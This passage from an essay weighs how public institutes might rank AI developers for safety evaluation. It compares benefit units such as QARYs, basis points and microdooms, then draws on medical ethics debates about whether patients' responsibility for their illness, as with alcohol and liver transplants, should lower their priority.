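The modellers called their inputs first-pass guesses, mostly second-hand, and hadn't discussed the Atlas figures with its main organisers. The weights for relevance matter most. Switching from one plausible view of which research topics are useful to another can change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of a thousand. The modellers also counted research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, so a research year now is worth about six that begin eight years from now. The student group ranks first among the four student programmes if this discount rate is much higher, and joint last if it is very low.

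Better inputs wouldn't make the QARY suitable for ranking developers, though. It measures research labour, whereas a QALY measures patients' health gains. The calculation reflects harm prevented only indirectly, through the weight for relevance. An institute can't use QARYs to choose between a month of testing at B and a month at C, or between hiring an evaluator and funding a PhD student.

### Ranking tests and attacks by harm

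*Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?* comes closer to the formula because it does include harm. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Its writers took a table of AI risks from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French research centre, with a probability and a severity for each. They then scored how well existing benchmarks covered each risk, from 0 to 10, and calculated

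$$\text{need} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity} \times (10 - \text{coverage}).$$

Social media echo chambers ranked first with a score of 225, based on a probability of 75%, a severity of 30 and no coverage. AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build scored 45, based on a probability of 25%, a severity of 90 and coverage of 8. Both have an expected severity of 22.5, so their scores differ only because of coverage.

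That is a reasonable way to find neglected risks, but it leaves out $r$ and $a$. The writers treat a new benchmark as if it would eliminate the risk it measures. The concentration of power in a few companies came second, with a score of 130. It got full marks for needing a test, although the writers' own table lists it as "unassessable". The writers acknowledge that benchmarks only help if developers use them, and that the scores are subjective.

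Murray and colleagues designed a more careful method, partly to direct scarce resources for reducing risk. They describe a specific attack, break it into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators of what a model can do, usually benchmark scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each step. Finally, they run simulations to combine the answers.

Breaking an attack into steps shows where defenders should work. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 90%, 90% and 10%. The whole attack succeeds 8.1% of the time. If AI raises the first step to 100%, the attack still succeeds only 9% of the time. If AI instead raises the last step to 50%, the attack succeeds 40.5% of the time, five times as often as before. Defenders should therefore concentrate on the last step, and evaluators should check whether models can help with it. Murray and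 colleagues also suggest running further tests on whichever uncertain number most affects the high end of the risk estimate.

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), contains nine such models for cyberattacks, the only area where the group has tested the method in depth. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm. The result is a ranking of attack steps. Ranking developers would also require information on what each developer's model can do, who can use it, and how the company responds to bad news.

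A developer faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it decides where to use its own *red-teamers*, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, calls this an optimisation problem and suggests that AI systems might solve it better than people. He would require the AI to explain its choices and humans to approve any large shift.

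### The missing unit

AI safety has several candidate units of benefit, but none of them does the job that the QALY does in medicine.

Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write common risk thresholds for all developers. For hacking, they measured expected harm in dollars. They wanted to use expected harm for biological weapons too, but had too little evidence to estimate it. For AI that automates AI research, they measured how fast AI was progressing instead of harm. An institute with one free month therefore couldn't use their method to choose between reviewing B's hacking risks and reviewing C's biological ones.

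Even within hacking, people have to agree on what to count. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, including spending on defence. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, about a thirtieth as much. People also have to agree on how to weigh money against lives. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. For harms below those thresholds, their laws don't specify how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death.

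Some funders avoid the exchange rate by counting only existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They measure benefit in *basis points*, each a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in that risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay commissioned by the charity-research group SoGive, puts the cost of a basis point through technical AI safety research at between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. It suggests that funders should eagerly pay about $5.4 million per basis point and reject anything above roughly $3 billion. The range for safety research runs from below the first figure to a large fraction of the second, so it gives a funder little guidance.

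A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. One calculation in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that increasing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would reduce the risk by ten percentage points, with each new person contributing equally and so averting about 10 microdooms. But a commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that the next person should be expected to achieve less than the average person, and suggested assuming a fixed reduction for each doubling of effort. If the same ten points are spread evenly over the doublings between 350 and 10,000 people, the next person to join averts about 85 microdooms and the last about 3.

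Both units also exclude the benefit of preventing lesser harms. A review that prevented a billion dollars in ransomware damage would score zero unless it also reduced the chance of extinction.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much more harm a person could do with a model than with ordinary tools. Uplift usefully includes a counterfactual, and researchers can measure it in experiments. But it measures a system's danger, not the benefit of reviewing it. Mougan and colleagues doubt that any single number could capture that benefit, because one evaluation may be more realistic while another is more reliable. They think regulators will still need to make a value judgement about which differences matter.

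Gan measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the monthly danger. In his main scenario, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the limit, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. That takes about 17 months if all computing power goes to safety. Halvings would be a convenient unit for comparing research projects if anyone could measure them, but Gan had to take the rate from forecasters' judgements.

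### Shared outcomes and shared findings

QALYs are easy to add up because one patient's recovery usually doesn't depend on whether another patient gets treated. The benefit of making one AI developer safer depends more on what other developers do. As Anterola and colleagues note, Google DeepMind has written that its safety framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection.

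Suppose a terrorist could get help with a weapon from either B's model or C's. B's safeguards have a 50% chance of failing and C's have a 40% chance, independently of each other. A terrorist who tries both models has a $1 - (0.5 \times 0.6) = 70\%$ chance of getting help. Perfect safeguards would lower this by 30 percentage points if only B had them, by 20 if only C did, and by 70 if both did, which is more than the sum of the two separate benefits.

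This can be a problem for an institute that assigns one month at a time. If both sets of safeguards were certain to fail, fixing only one would prevent nothing, so an institute that picked the most beneficial use of each month separately would never start on either. It would have to compare whole plans instead.

Helping one developer prevent a catastrophe is also less valuable if another developer may cause the same catastrophe anyway. If the catastrophe is irreversible and the other developer is 75% likely to cause it first, the help makes a difference only in the remaining 25% of cases.

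Findings can spread between developers too. A new way of detecting deception in one model may work on many others, whereas treating one patient with an existing drug doesn't improve anyone else's treatment. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* explores the comparison with public goods, which everybody can use without leaving less for others. Some of the benefit also lasts. Gan treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that protects a developer's later models as well as its current one.

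In the three-developer example, a month at A prevented only 1 unit of harm. If that month also produces a method that removes a tenth of the risk at B and C, it prevents another 5 units at B and 2 at C. The total rises to 8, which moves A from last place to first. This depends on A publishing the method and the other two using it.

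## The case for lowering the priority of those who knowingly take risks

In the three-developer example, careless developer B got two of the three months of review and careful developer A got none. A could complain that it had taken precautions at its own expense while B's carelessness moved B up the queue. In writing about people, mostly patients, philosophers and doctors have defended complaints of this kind on four grounds: luck, desert, fairness to whoever would otherwise bear the burden, and reciprocity.

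### Gambles and bad luck

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and not from choice. *Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight, 2013) explains that most of them rely on a distinction Ronald Dworkin drew in 1981. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the gambler should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. *Brute luck* is how any other risk turns out. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, and a person hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Dworkin thought that equality requires compensating the person hit by the meteorite but not the investor, who accepted a chance of loss in return for a chance of gain.

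Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the example of someone who suddenly goes blind because of a genetic condition. The blindness is brute luck, but if they had turned down suitable, affordable insurance, being worse off as a result is option luck.

Dworkin treated smokers who fall ill as gamblers who lost, according to *Egalitarianism, option luck*, although he accepted that the distinction between chosen risk and brute luck may be a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows why with a farmer choosing between a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. If the farmer picks the first and the crop freezes, the loss follows from a choice, but that choice raised the chance of losing the crop by only five percentage points, so most of the loss is brute luck.

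Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen developed their own versions of luck egalitarianism in 1989. Arneson wanted everyone to have equally good options at some point in life, allowing for differences in people's ability to use them. He accepted later inequalities if they came from voluntary choices or negligence. Cohen similarly held that genuine choice excuses inequalities that would otherwise be unjust. Dworkin relied on everyday ethics to decide what counts as a choice, whereas Arneson and Cohen left that to the best theory of free will. If that theory showed that nobody is responsible for anything, their view would require equal outcomes for everyone.

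On its own, Dworkin's distinction permits refusing to help a gambler who loses, because the gambler has no claim to help on grounds of equality. Critics find this too harsh, and many luck egalitarians add other principles to soften it. Arneson later proposed that the moral value of helping someone depends on how much they gain, how badly off they are and how responsible they are for their situation. On this view, responsibility lowers a person's priority without reducing it to zero.

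In *Drinking in the last chance saloon*, Albertsen (2016) applies the theory to liver transplants. Jack and James have similar education, incomes and family histories, but Jack drinks heavily and James doesn't. Twenty years later both need a new liver, Jack because of alcohol and James for an unrelated reason. Albertsen would give James the next liver, though Jack still has a weaker claim to one. Patients with and without alcohol-related disease survive about equally well after a transplant, so expected benefit doesn't explain James's priority.

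Some luck egalitarians would prefer to tax unhealthy behaviour and treat everyone. Albertsen replies that the tax revenue would not supply more livers, and about 15,000 Americans were waiting for the 7,000 available each year. Shlomi Segall has suggested a lottery weighted in favour of patients like James, but Albertsen considers this unfair to them too.

### Comparing people in similar circumstances

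Albertsen made Jack and James alike in every respect except drinking, but real patients also differ in ways they never chose. To account for such differences, the economist John Roemer proposes dividing a population into *types*, groups of people with similar circumstances (*Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, 2024). He uses sex, race and a rural or urban background, with two values each, and IQ and parental income, with four levels each. This gives $2^3 \times 4^2 = 128$ types, with about 8,000 people in each if the population is a million.

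Roemer measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Suppose a man from an advantaged type and a woman from a disadvantaged one each earn more than 60% of the people in their own type. Roemer says they have made equal effort, even if the man studied for many more hours, because her circumstances made studying harder.

The same method can assign responsibility for illness. Eugen Huzum, a critic, describes Roemer's smoking example in a chapter of Olaru's *Autonomy, Responsibility, and Health Care* (2008). Suppose 60-year-old male steelworkers have smoked for 30 years on average and 60-year-old female professors for 10. A steelworker who has smoked for 30 years isn't responsible for the habit, but a professor who has smoked for 15 years is partly responsible. Roemer suggested charging patients for treatment in proportion to their responsibility, so a patient who was 80% responsible for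 a disease would pay 80% of the cost.

Roemer's method tends to overstate responsibility, because it counts as effort any circumstance that researchers fail to measure. Roemer also accepts that a clinic might do better to treat everyone with the same disease alike. Questions about a patient's way of life can invade privacy and damage trust in the doctor. A health ministry could instead consider differences between types when it divides its budget among diseases.

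### Desert

People can be responsible for outcomes they don't deserve. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is responsible for his own death but doesn't deserve to die. Anyone arguing from desert therefore has to show that a patient's choice was bad enough to make lower priority a fitting response, not just that the patient made it.

Brudney (2007) argues in *Are Alcoholics Less Deserving of Liver Transplants?* that drinking weakens a patient's claim to a liver only when it becomes callous indifference to other people's needs. By that standard, Albertsen would need to know more about Jack before moving him down the list.

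The idea that people should get what they deserve could justify refusing treatment even when there is enough for everyone, which may be why few people defend it openly. Huzum points out that most supporters of responsibility criteria explicitly reject punishment as a reason for them. He also argues that being ill is punishment enough, and that a lower place on the list can amount to a death sentence.

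### Fairness to the people who were careful

The argument from third parties is about the other patients who need care. Huzum describes a case from the economist Julian Le Grand in which a drunk driver hits a man who is walking his dog. Both need emergency care, and the hospital can treat only one at a time. Le Grand would treat the pedestrian first, even in a private hospital where only the driver had insurance. One of the two has to wait, and only the driver chose to risk an accident, so treating the pedestrian first doesn't require a judgement about the driver's character.

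In *Justice and liability in organ allocation*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the principles of justice that govern self-defence also apply to some decisions about scarce organs. In his view, alcoholics are generally liable to lower priority for liver transplants because they are responsible for needing them. He accepts that there are practical obstacles to extending this to all self-inflicted illness, and that singling out alcoholics may seem unfair.

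In the best-known practical proposal, *Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?*, Moss and Siegler (1991) suggested placing patients with alcohol-related liver disease lower on the waiting list, without excluding them. American surgeons performed fewer than 2,000 liver transplants in 1989, and treating alcoholics equally could have added more than 30,000 candidates a year, though nobody knew how many would be eligible. Moss and Siegler thought it fairer to give a first healthy liver to a child born with a liver disease than a second to an adult born with one.

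Because Moss and Siegler accepted that alcoholism is a disease with partly hereditary causes, they blamed these patients only for not getting treatment during the 10 to 20 years of heavy drinking that it takes to destroy a liver. Treatment was available, and more than two-thirds of those who accepted it improved. They therefore made an exception for patients who had stopped drinking and had never been offered treatment. They also thought that poor patients had a stronger claim than rich ones, because many treatment programmes were closed to people without money or insurance.

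Moss and Siegler limited their proposal to resources as scarce as livers. Alcoholics would keep their fair share of blood, surgery and intensive-care beds, and people whose choices cause medical problems could pay higher insurance premiums. They also feared that the public would stop supporting transplants if alcoholics received more than half of the livers. This argument is about consequences, so it would apply even if the public were wrong about who is to blame.

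### Reciprocity and organ donors

Reciprocity means giving priority to people who have protected others or eased a shortage. In the United States, people who have donated a kidney get priority if they later need one themselves. Israel goes further. According to *Points mean prizes*, its Organ Transplant Act 2008 created three levels of priority:

- Maximum priority goes to people who donated an organ to a stranger while alive, or who had a parent, sibling or child who became a donor after death.
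- Regular priority goes to people who hold a donor card.
- Second priority, the lowest of the three, goes to people with a close relative who holds a donor card.

*Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* explains that card holders must register at least three years in advance and that their points break ties between patients with similar medical needs. Singapore combines priority with an opt-out system, so people who leave the donor pool move down the waiting list. Israel presents its rule as a reward, while Singapore's works as a penalty, but the two are hard to separate on a waiting list because moving one patient up moves others down.

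The Israeli rule can't rest on individual responsibility alone, since patients can get maximum priority for something a relative did. Its main aim is to increase donation. *Effect of persuasive messages on National Health Service Organ Donor Registrations* describes a small test of whether reciprocity could do that. When researchers asked medical students whether they would donate their organs after death, 59% agreed. This rose to 94% when the students could choose to donate only to other people on the register. Saying yes to a researcher is easier than registering, so the real effect is probably smaller.

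### The dispute over unvaccinated patients

By mid-2021 COVID-19 vaccines were free and widely available in the United States, but many people chose not to be vaccinated, and hospitals sometimes ran short of beds and staff. Ruth Marcus argued in the *Washington Post* that doctors should be allowed to give vaccinated patients priority. Daniel Wikler disagreed, partly because doctors owe their patients loyalty without judgement.

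Persad and Largent, in *COVID-19 Vaccine Refusal and Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (2022), took a middle position. They ranked reciprocity below preventing harm and reducing health inequalities. For simplicity, they assumed it should only break ties between similar patients, and only when it fits with both of those aims. But they left open whether it could be given more weight, as it is for past kidney donors.

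Persad and Largent tested the framework on official guidance for Paxlovid, a then-scarce antiviral. The US National Institutes of Health had put patients with weakened immune systems in the top tier, together with unvaccinated people who were over 75, or over 65 with a chronic condition. Younger unvaccinated people with risk factors were in the second tier, above all vaccinated patients with normal immune systems. Persad and Largent would put patients with weakened immune systems first, and would rank vaccinated patients who were older or chronically ill above younger unvaccinated ones. They wouldn't put young vaccinated patients ahead of old unvaccinated ones, because the older group had much more to gain from the drug.

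Persad and Largent replied to Wikler that policymakers, not bedside doctors, should set the rules for rationing in a pandemic. They answered the worry that hospitals would go on to judge every past choice by arguing that a choice should count only if it is easy to verify, widely available and directly linked to the outcome. Vaccination met all three conditions. A gap in access could still make the rule unfair, but in early 2022 members of racial and ethnic minorities reported being vaccinated at above-average rates. Persad and Largent therefore warned that favouring unvaccinated adults could widen some inequalities.

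### What Norwegian doctors thought

Most doctors in the one national survey of the question rejected personal responsibility as a criterion for setting priorities. Bringedal and Feiring (2011), in *On the relevance of personal responsibility in priority setting*, added questions to a 2008 survey of a representative panel of Norwegian doctors, and 1,072 of 1,649 (65%) replied. The doctors rated their agreement with five statements on a five-point scale.

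Only 17.1% of the doctors surveyed agreed, partly or completely, that healthcare priority should depend on the patient's responsibility for the disease. Agreement rose to 26.9% when the statement was about scarce organ transplants, which fits Moss and Siegler's view that extreme scarcity makes a difference, but the survey had no question about the doctors' reasons. The least popular statement was that patients responsible for their disease should pay more towards their care, although many philosophers consider a charge milder than a longer wait.

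The doctors also distinguished between risks. About a third would consider smoking, alcohol, drug abuse or dangerous sports when setting priorities, while half would not consider weight, diet or exercise. Bringedal and Feiring suspected that moral disapproval could affect doctors' estimates of benefit. People often assume that alcoholics do badly after a liver transplant, but some evidence suggests that they do better than patients whose livers were damaged by a virus. An allocator who disapproves of an AI developer could similarly underestimate the chance that it would act on an evaluator's findings.

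### The argument applied to AI developers

Luck egalitarianism is the hardest of the four arguments to extend to AI, because it is about how well people's lives go, and nobody owes two companies equal success. The arguments from third parties and reciprocity are easier to extend, because they require only that claimants' choices made a shortage worse or better.

Suppose two developers each ask a publicly funded institute for a month of evaluator time, which would prevent the same amount of harm at either one. Outside testers had warned both that their safeguards were weak. One delayed its next model by three months to work on its safeguards and lost £40 million in sales. The other released on schedule and made £40 million. The second developer has a weaker claim on public help because it was warned, could have delayed its release, and profited from not doing so.

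All three conditions matter. A developer that nobody warned resembles Moss and Siegler's patient who was never offered treatment. One that would have gone bankrupt by waiting is more like the farmer choosing between cold and flooding. Profit matters because Dworkin argues that people who gamble for a gain should bear the risk of loss. A developer that keeps the revenue from an early release but asks the public to pay for the repairs is passing that loss to others.

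The careful developer's complaint is harder for Dworkin to explain. The developer may have slowed down hoping its rivals would too, but knowing they might not. If they then overtake it, it has lost a calculated gamble, so by his definition it has only suffered bad option luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which one person cooperates and the other exploits them, and says the resulting inequality is plausibly unjust. Reciprocity explains the complaint better, because the careful developer took a loss that protected other people.

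Roemer's method would be hard to use here. His types contain thousands of people, but dividing the dozen or so developers with safety frameworks by size, funding and release method would leave one or two in each group. Also, if every company in a group rushed, the usual amount of rushing would count as a circumstance, and nobody would be held responsible for it.

Persad and Largent's three conditions are more practical. An institute can verify whether a developer accepted outside testing before release, and testing is directly linked to how much help the developer will need later. But testing isn't widely available while evaluators are scarce, so a small company that couldn't find an evaluator shouldn't lose priority for releasing without outside testing.

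Taking responsibility into account can reduce the amount of harm the institute prevents, depending on how it does so. In the three-developer example, ranking by expected benefit prevented 11.5 units of harm. Using B's carelessness only to break ties would change nothing, because there were no ties. If the institute instead reduced the value of each month at B by 30%, it would help C, then B, then C again, and prevent 11 units. Refusing to help B at all would lower the total to 7, and the public would bear the extra harm. Charging B for its two months would leave the total at 11.5.

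### Calls to withhold safety work

Some people in AI safety don't want researchers to share any of their work with the leading developers. Critics have objected, for example, to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that these companies have driven a race to build larger models, and that people who take the jobs end up supporting it. They also say that safety teams can come to exist only for show, while still helping a company recruit idealistic staff and resist stricter rules.

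Opponents reply that researchers inside a company can watch what it does, influence colleagues who work on capabilities, and report recklessness that outsiders would never see. Both sides are mainly arguing about what the work would achieve. The critics also worry about complicity, which concerns what a researcher should be willing to take part in. Neither reason depends on the company having forfeited a claim to help, so these critics can still welcome work inside the company that would make its products narrower and safer. Someone who believed the company deserved less help would have a reason to withhold even that work.

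## The case against counting responsibility

If James gets the next liver because Jack drank, Jack may die. Critics think that is too harsh. They also doubt that doctors can tell how responsible a patient is, and some doubt that anybody is responsible in a way that would justify giving them lower priority. Supporters have answers to most of these objections, but the answers usually leave fewer cases in which responsibility would count.

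### The driver left by the road

In 1999 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson described a driver who makes an illegal turn and hits another car. When the emergency services learn that he was at fault and uninsured, they leave him to die by the side of the road. Luck egalitarians don't object to inequalities that come from people's own choices, so Anderson argued that their theory would allow this.

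Knight (2015), in *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection*, assesses seven replies. Shlomi Segall argues that equality is only one value among several, and that people's basic needs matter too, so society should treat the driver. He adds that this can't conflict with equality as he understands it, because helping someone so badly off makes outcomes more equal. Knight objects that a duty to meet basic needs at any cost could commit a health service to huge spending for a tiny gain. He also thinks Segall gives up much of luck egalitarianism's appeal, because if equality is never objectionable, nobody can complain when a meteorite leaves a hard worker no better off than a lazy one.

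Knight prefers replies that luck egalitarians can give without borrowing another principle. One involves Bert, a motorcyclist who won't wear a helmet because he enjoys the wind in his hair. A terrible crash may change Bert so much that it would be unfair to hold him fully responsible for his earlier self's choices. The state could then pay for his treatment but not for a new motorcycle. Making a patient's claim depend on how much an accident changed him seems odd. Knight answers that governments can't tell who has changed, so they should give everyone the benefit of the doubt.

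Knight also questions whether people should bear the full loss when a gamble goes wrong. Most people who ride without a helmet come to no harm, so an injured rider has had worse luck than others who made the same choice. Knight would give all of them the expected value of that choice. Suppose one rider in a hundred crashes and ends up with nothing, while the others each have 10 units of wellbeing. The expected value is 9.9. If the 99 uninjured riders each give up 0.1 units, the injured rider also ends up with 9.9. Money can be shared this way, but livers for transplant can't, because drinkers who stay healthy have none to spare.

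Anderson's case also differs from a transplant list because nobody else needs the ambulance. When two patients need one liver, one of them faces a harsh outcome under any rule, so the harshness objection is no help in deciding which one.

### A threshold of need

Another way to avoid harshness is to count responsibility only when doing so leaves nobody in severe need. Ben Davies and Julian Savulescu examine this idea in *From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility*. Lynette ignored her doctor's advice to exercise and now has mild back pain, while George has back pain from a slipped disc. If the physiotherapist sees George first, Lynette's wait is uncomfortable but doesn't leave her in severe need.

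The case of Solomon and Sunita, who both need a liver, is a problem for this idea. Solomon drank heavily and repeatedly refused help to stop, and Sunita caught hepatitis B as a child. Only one liver is available, so one of them will be in severe need whatever the doctors do. Davies and Savulescu therefore let responsibility count below the threshold too, but give it less weight there. It can cancel Lynette's claim to priority but only weaken Solomon's. If he and Sunita are in similar danger, she comes first. But if he has a 90% chance of dying without immediate treatment and she has a 5% chance of dying in the next month, he comes first.

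Knight's worry about imposing large losses for small gains applies to any threshold with absolute priority. In his example, 100 units is enough, and people's own choices have left half the population with 200 and the other half with 99.9. Absolute priority would require society to move everyone to 100, so half the people would each lose 100 units and the other half would each gain 0.1. Davies and Savulescu avoid this by giving the threshold strong but not absolute weight. Their version gives responsibility a small role in transplants, where it would matter only between patients with similar need.

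### What a doctor can know

Even that small role requires evidence about patients' choices. *Bolstering the epistemic argument against desert-based medical resource allocation* bases the *epistemic argument* on two premises: doctors shouldn't allocate resources using unreliable information, and information about how much patients deserve compared with one another is unreliable. Information is reliable, on the paper's definition, if doctors can get it for most of the patients and it is at least moderately likely to be right.

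Doctors often record a patient's drinking but rarely a stressful career, which may be just as unhealthy. Patients understate how much they drink and smoke, and they would have more reason to if they could lose their place in the queue by telling the truth. Some unhealthy choices also benefit other people, such as the choice to work as a firefighter, whose lungs can fail after years of breathing smoke.

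Even with complete records, a doctor may not know whether a patient could have done better. *The Ethics of Making Patients Responsible* (Hansson, 2018) gives an example in which, out of every 100 smokers, 90 are able to quit and 60 do. Of the 40 who still smoke, 10 couldn't have quit, so a doctor who blames all 40 is wrong about a quarter of them.

Savulescu replies that we should judge patients on how they respond to a fair chance to change, and ignore how they became ill. He calls such a chance a *golden opportunity*, meaning a realistic offer of a way of life that is either as good as the present one and less risky, or better and no riskier. In his example, doctors advise Jim, a chain smoker, to switch to e-cigarettes. Jim refuses and later needs a lung transplant. The doctors don't have to investigate his past, because they made the offer themselves. Many members of the public may think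 similarly. Davies, De Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Healthcare*, describe experiments on kidney allocation in which people gave particular weight to whether a patient had stopped an unhealthy habit after diagnosis.

Davies and Savulescu would look for repeated refusals, partly because a pattern of behaviour helps show whether the patient was in control. But doctors would have to separate patients who refuse help from those who accept it and fail. Suppose that those of Hansson's smokers who are able to quit have a two-thirds chance of succeeding at each attempt. After two attempts, 10 of them still smoke, along with the 10 who can't quit, so the chance that a remaining smoker could have quit is 50%. After three attempts it is 25%. A long record of failed attempts is therefore weaker evidence that a smoker is to blame than a short one.

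*Bolstering the epistemic argument* accepts that Jim deserves lower priority for refusing the offer, but adds that other patients may deserve even lower priority for other reasons. For example, two COVID-19 patients might need the same bed. One is a kind person who believed misinformation and didn't get vaccinated. The other commits hate crimes, plans to commit more, and got vaccinated only because his employer required it. Prioritising by vaccination status would favour the second patient, although he seems to deserve the bed less.

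This is a good argument against ranking patients by how deserving they are overall, but it doesn't affect the argument from fairness to other patients, which doesn't require judging anyone's character.

The paper also concedes that even poor evidence about what patients deserve might be better than nothing in a tie, but argues that exact ties are too rare to justify collecting that evidence, because doctors can also compare ages and waiting times. That may be true of transplant lists, but ties are common under ventilator guidelines with broad tiers, such as New York's.

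### Doubts about responsibility itself

Shaw (2024), in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*, raises a more general doubt. If biology and upbringing determine all our decisions, a smoker's decision to keep smoking was inevitable. If they leave something open, sceptics say the rest is randomness, which doesn't make the smoker responsible either. Shaw treats this as grounds for doubt, not as proof that nobody is responsible. She argues that we should be very sure before harming someone, especially when the harm is severe, and that philosophers can't offer that certainty while they still disagree about free will.

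Responsibility would also not be enough to justify giving a patient lower priority. Shaw argues that the patient must have done something morally wrong, and that the penalty must be proportionate to it. She compares Bob, who crashes without a seatbelt, with Celandine, who crashes while trying to run someone over. It's much easier to believe that Celandine should wait for treatment than that Bob should. Most patients who harm their own health are more like Bob. A smoker risks an early death and adds very little to any one taxpayer's bill, so it's hard to call smoking selfish.

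Knight reaches a milder conclusion from the same doubt about free will. He would treat apparently reckless people as partly responsible, which reduces the penalty without removing it.

Shaw's demand for certainty resembles the standard of proof in a criminal trial. But Lok Chan and colleagues, whom *Bolstering the epistemic argument* cites, argue that a lower place on a waiting list isn't a punishment. Doctors move one patient down only because they have chosen another, and needn't condemn anyone. So even if certainty is impossible, somebody could still say that the liver should go to the patient who is less likely to be responsible. Shaw answers that this would stigmatise patients and their families when they are most vulnerable, and make other patients distrust the health service. That may well be right, but the objection is now about the effects of blame and no longer depends on free will.

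### Discrimination and disrespect

A rule that lowers some patients' priority because of their past choices might be wrongful discrimination. Albertsen (2023), in *Discrimination Based on Personal Responsibility*, tests this against two families of theories. In one, discrimination is wrong because it harms members of a *socially salient group*, one whose membership affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Albertsen accepts that a lower place in the queue harms patients. But people who are responsible for an illness aren't such a group, because the same person can be responsible for bad teeth and not for injuries from a car crash.

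In the other family of theories, discrimination is wrong when it is disrespectful. Albertsen uses Benjamin Eidelson's definition of discrimination, which doesn't require the people treated worse to belong to a salient group. The policy does count as discrimination under this definition, because it treats some patients worse on account of how the health service regards them. Albertsen argues that it still isn't disrespectful, because officials can ask people to wait longer without despising them or implying that they are worth less. Officials who consider patients' past decisions also take them seriously as people who can make decisions, perhaps more than officials who ignore those decisions.

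This defence depends on large assumptions. Albertsen supposes that everyone had roughly equal opportunities to be healthy, that doctors can easily tell who is responsible, and that the rule covers every kind of risky behaviour. He accepts that a badly run policy in an unequal society would probably be harmful and disrespectful.

Real policies tend to penalise some risky choices and ignore others. Shaw reports that over a third of the local bodies that used to plan health services in England restricted some non-urgent surgery for smokers or obese patients. Such policies rarely mention skiing and horse-riding, which are also risky but are hobbies of richer people. A service that tried to penalise those as well would have to pry into everybody's life. Shaw's argument shows how hard it would be to run the ideal policy for which Albertsen's argument succeeds.

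### The doctor's role

Hansson distinguishes *task responsibility*, an obligation to do something about a problem, from *blame responsibility*, being at fault for it. Good doctors give patients plenty of task responsibility and very little blame. They tell a smoker "you can quit", and if the smoker fails, they suggest another way to try. Hansson thinks this works better than blame, citing evidence that obese patients who face stigma are less successful at losing weight.

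If blame determined priority, doctors would have to look for faults in the patients they were trying to help. Patients would then have a reason to lie, and a doctor who doesn't know that a patient smokes may choose the wrong treatment.

Leaving the rules to policymakers, as Persad and Largent proposed, doesn't fully answer Hansson, because the information would still come from patients talking to doctors. Laboratory tests could replace some of it. Ferrarese, Perricone and colleagues (2026), in *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026*, describe a blood test that can detect alcohol use for weeks afterwards and a hair test that covers months. But a transfusion can make a sober patient test positive for more than two weeks, and they advise against refusing anyone a place on the list because of a single test result.

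### Six months without alcohol

Transplant doctors have long worked with a rule that mixes prognosis with blame. Patients with alcohol-related liver disease traditionally had to stop drinking for six months before joining the waiting list. According to *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis*, the original purpose was to give the liver time to recover, and by the late 1990s most American transplant programmes and insurers required the wait. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis* lists further reasons, including fears that patients would drink again and that the public and medical staff would think it unfair to give scarce livers to people with a self-inflicted disease.

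Some patients benefit from waiting. Ferrarese and colleagues cite a study of 633 people with advanced alcohol-related cirrhosis, in which 31% stopped drinking and recovered from the main complications. But few patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis, a sudden inflammation of the liver, could live long enough to qualify under the rule. Mathurin and Moreno (2011) put their six-month survival at about 30% when drugs fail, and most deaths from the disease come within two months.

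Mathurin and Moreno's team gave 26 such patients a transplant without the wait. Six months later, 77% were alive, against 23% of similar patients who didn't get a transplant, according to The Hospitalist's *Rethink Liver Allotment Process*. *Outcomes of early liver transplantation for patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis* (2018) reviewed 147 early transplants at 12 American centres. The typical patient had been sober for 55 days, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

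Two later studies compared these patients with other transplant recipients. *Early liver transplantation for severe alcohol-related hepatitis not responding to medical treatment* (Louvet, Labreuche and colleagues) compared them with patients who had waited at least six months. *Outcomes following liver transplant for alcohol-associated liver disease* (Schroeder, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) compared them with patients who had cirrhosis. The table shows the results for the hepatitis patients, with some figures from *Steatotic liver disease and liver transplantation*, a review by Colmenero, Crespo and colleagues (2025).

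| Study | Hepatitis patients | Survival | Drank again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathurin and Moreno | 26 | 77% at 6 months | 3 patients, all after 6 months |
| 12 American centres | 147 | 94% at 1 year, 84% at 3 years | 25% at 3 years |
| Louvet and colleagues | 68 | 90% at 2 years | 34% at 2 years |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 34 | 97% at 3 years | 45% at 3 years |

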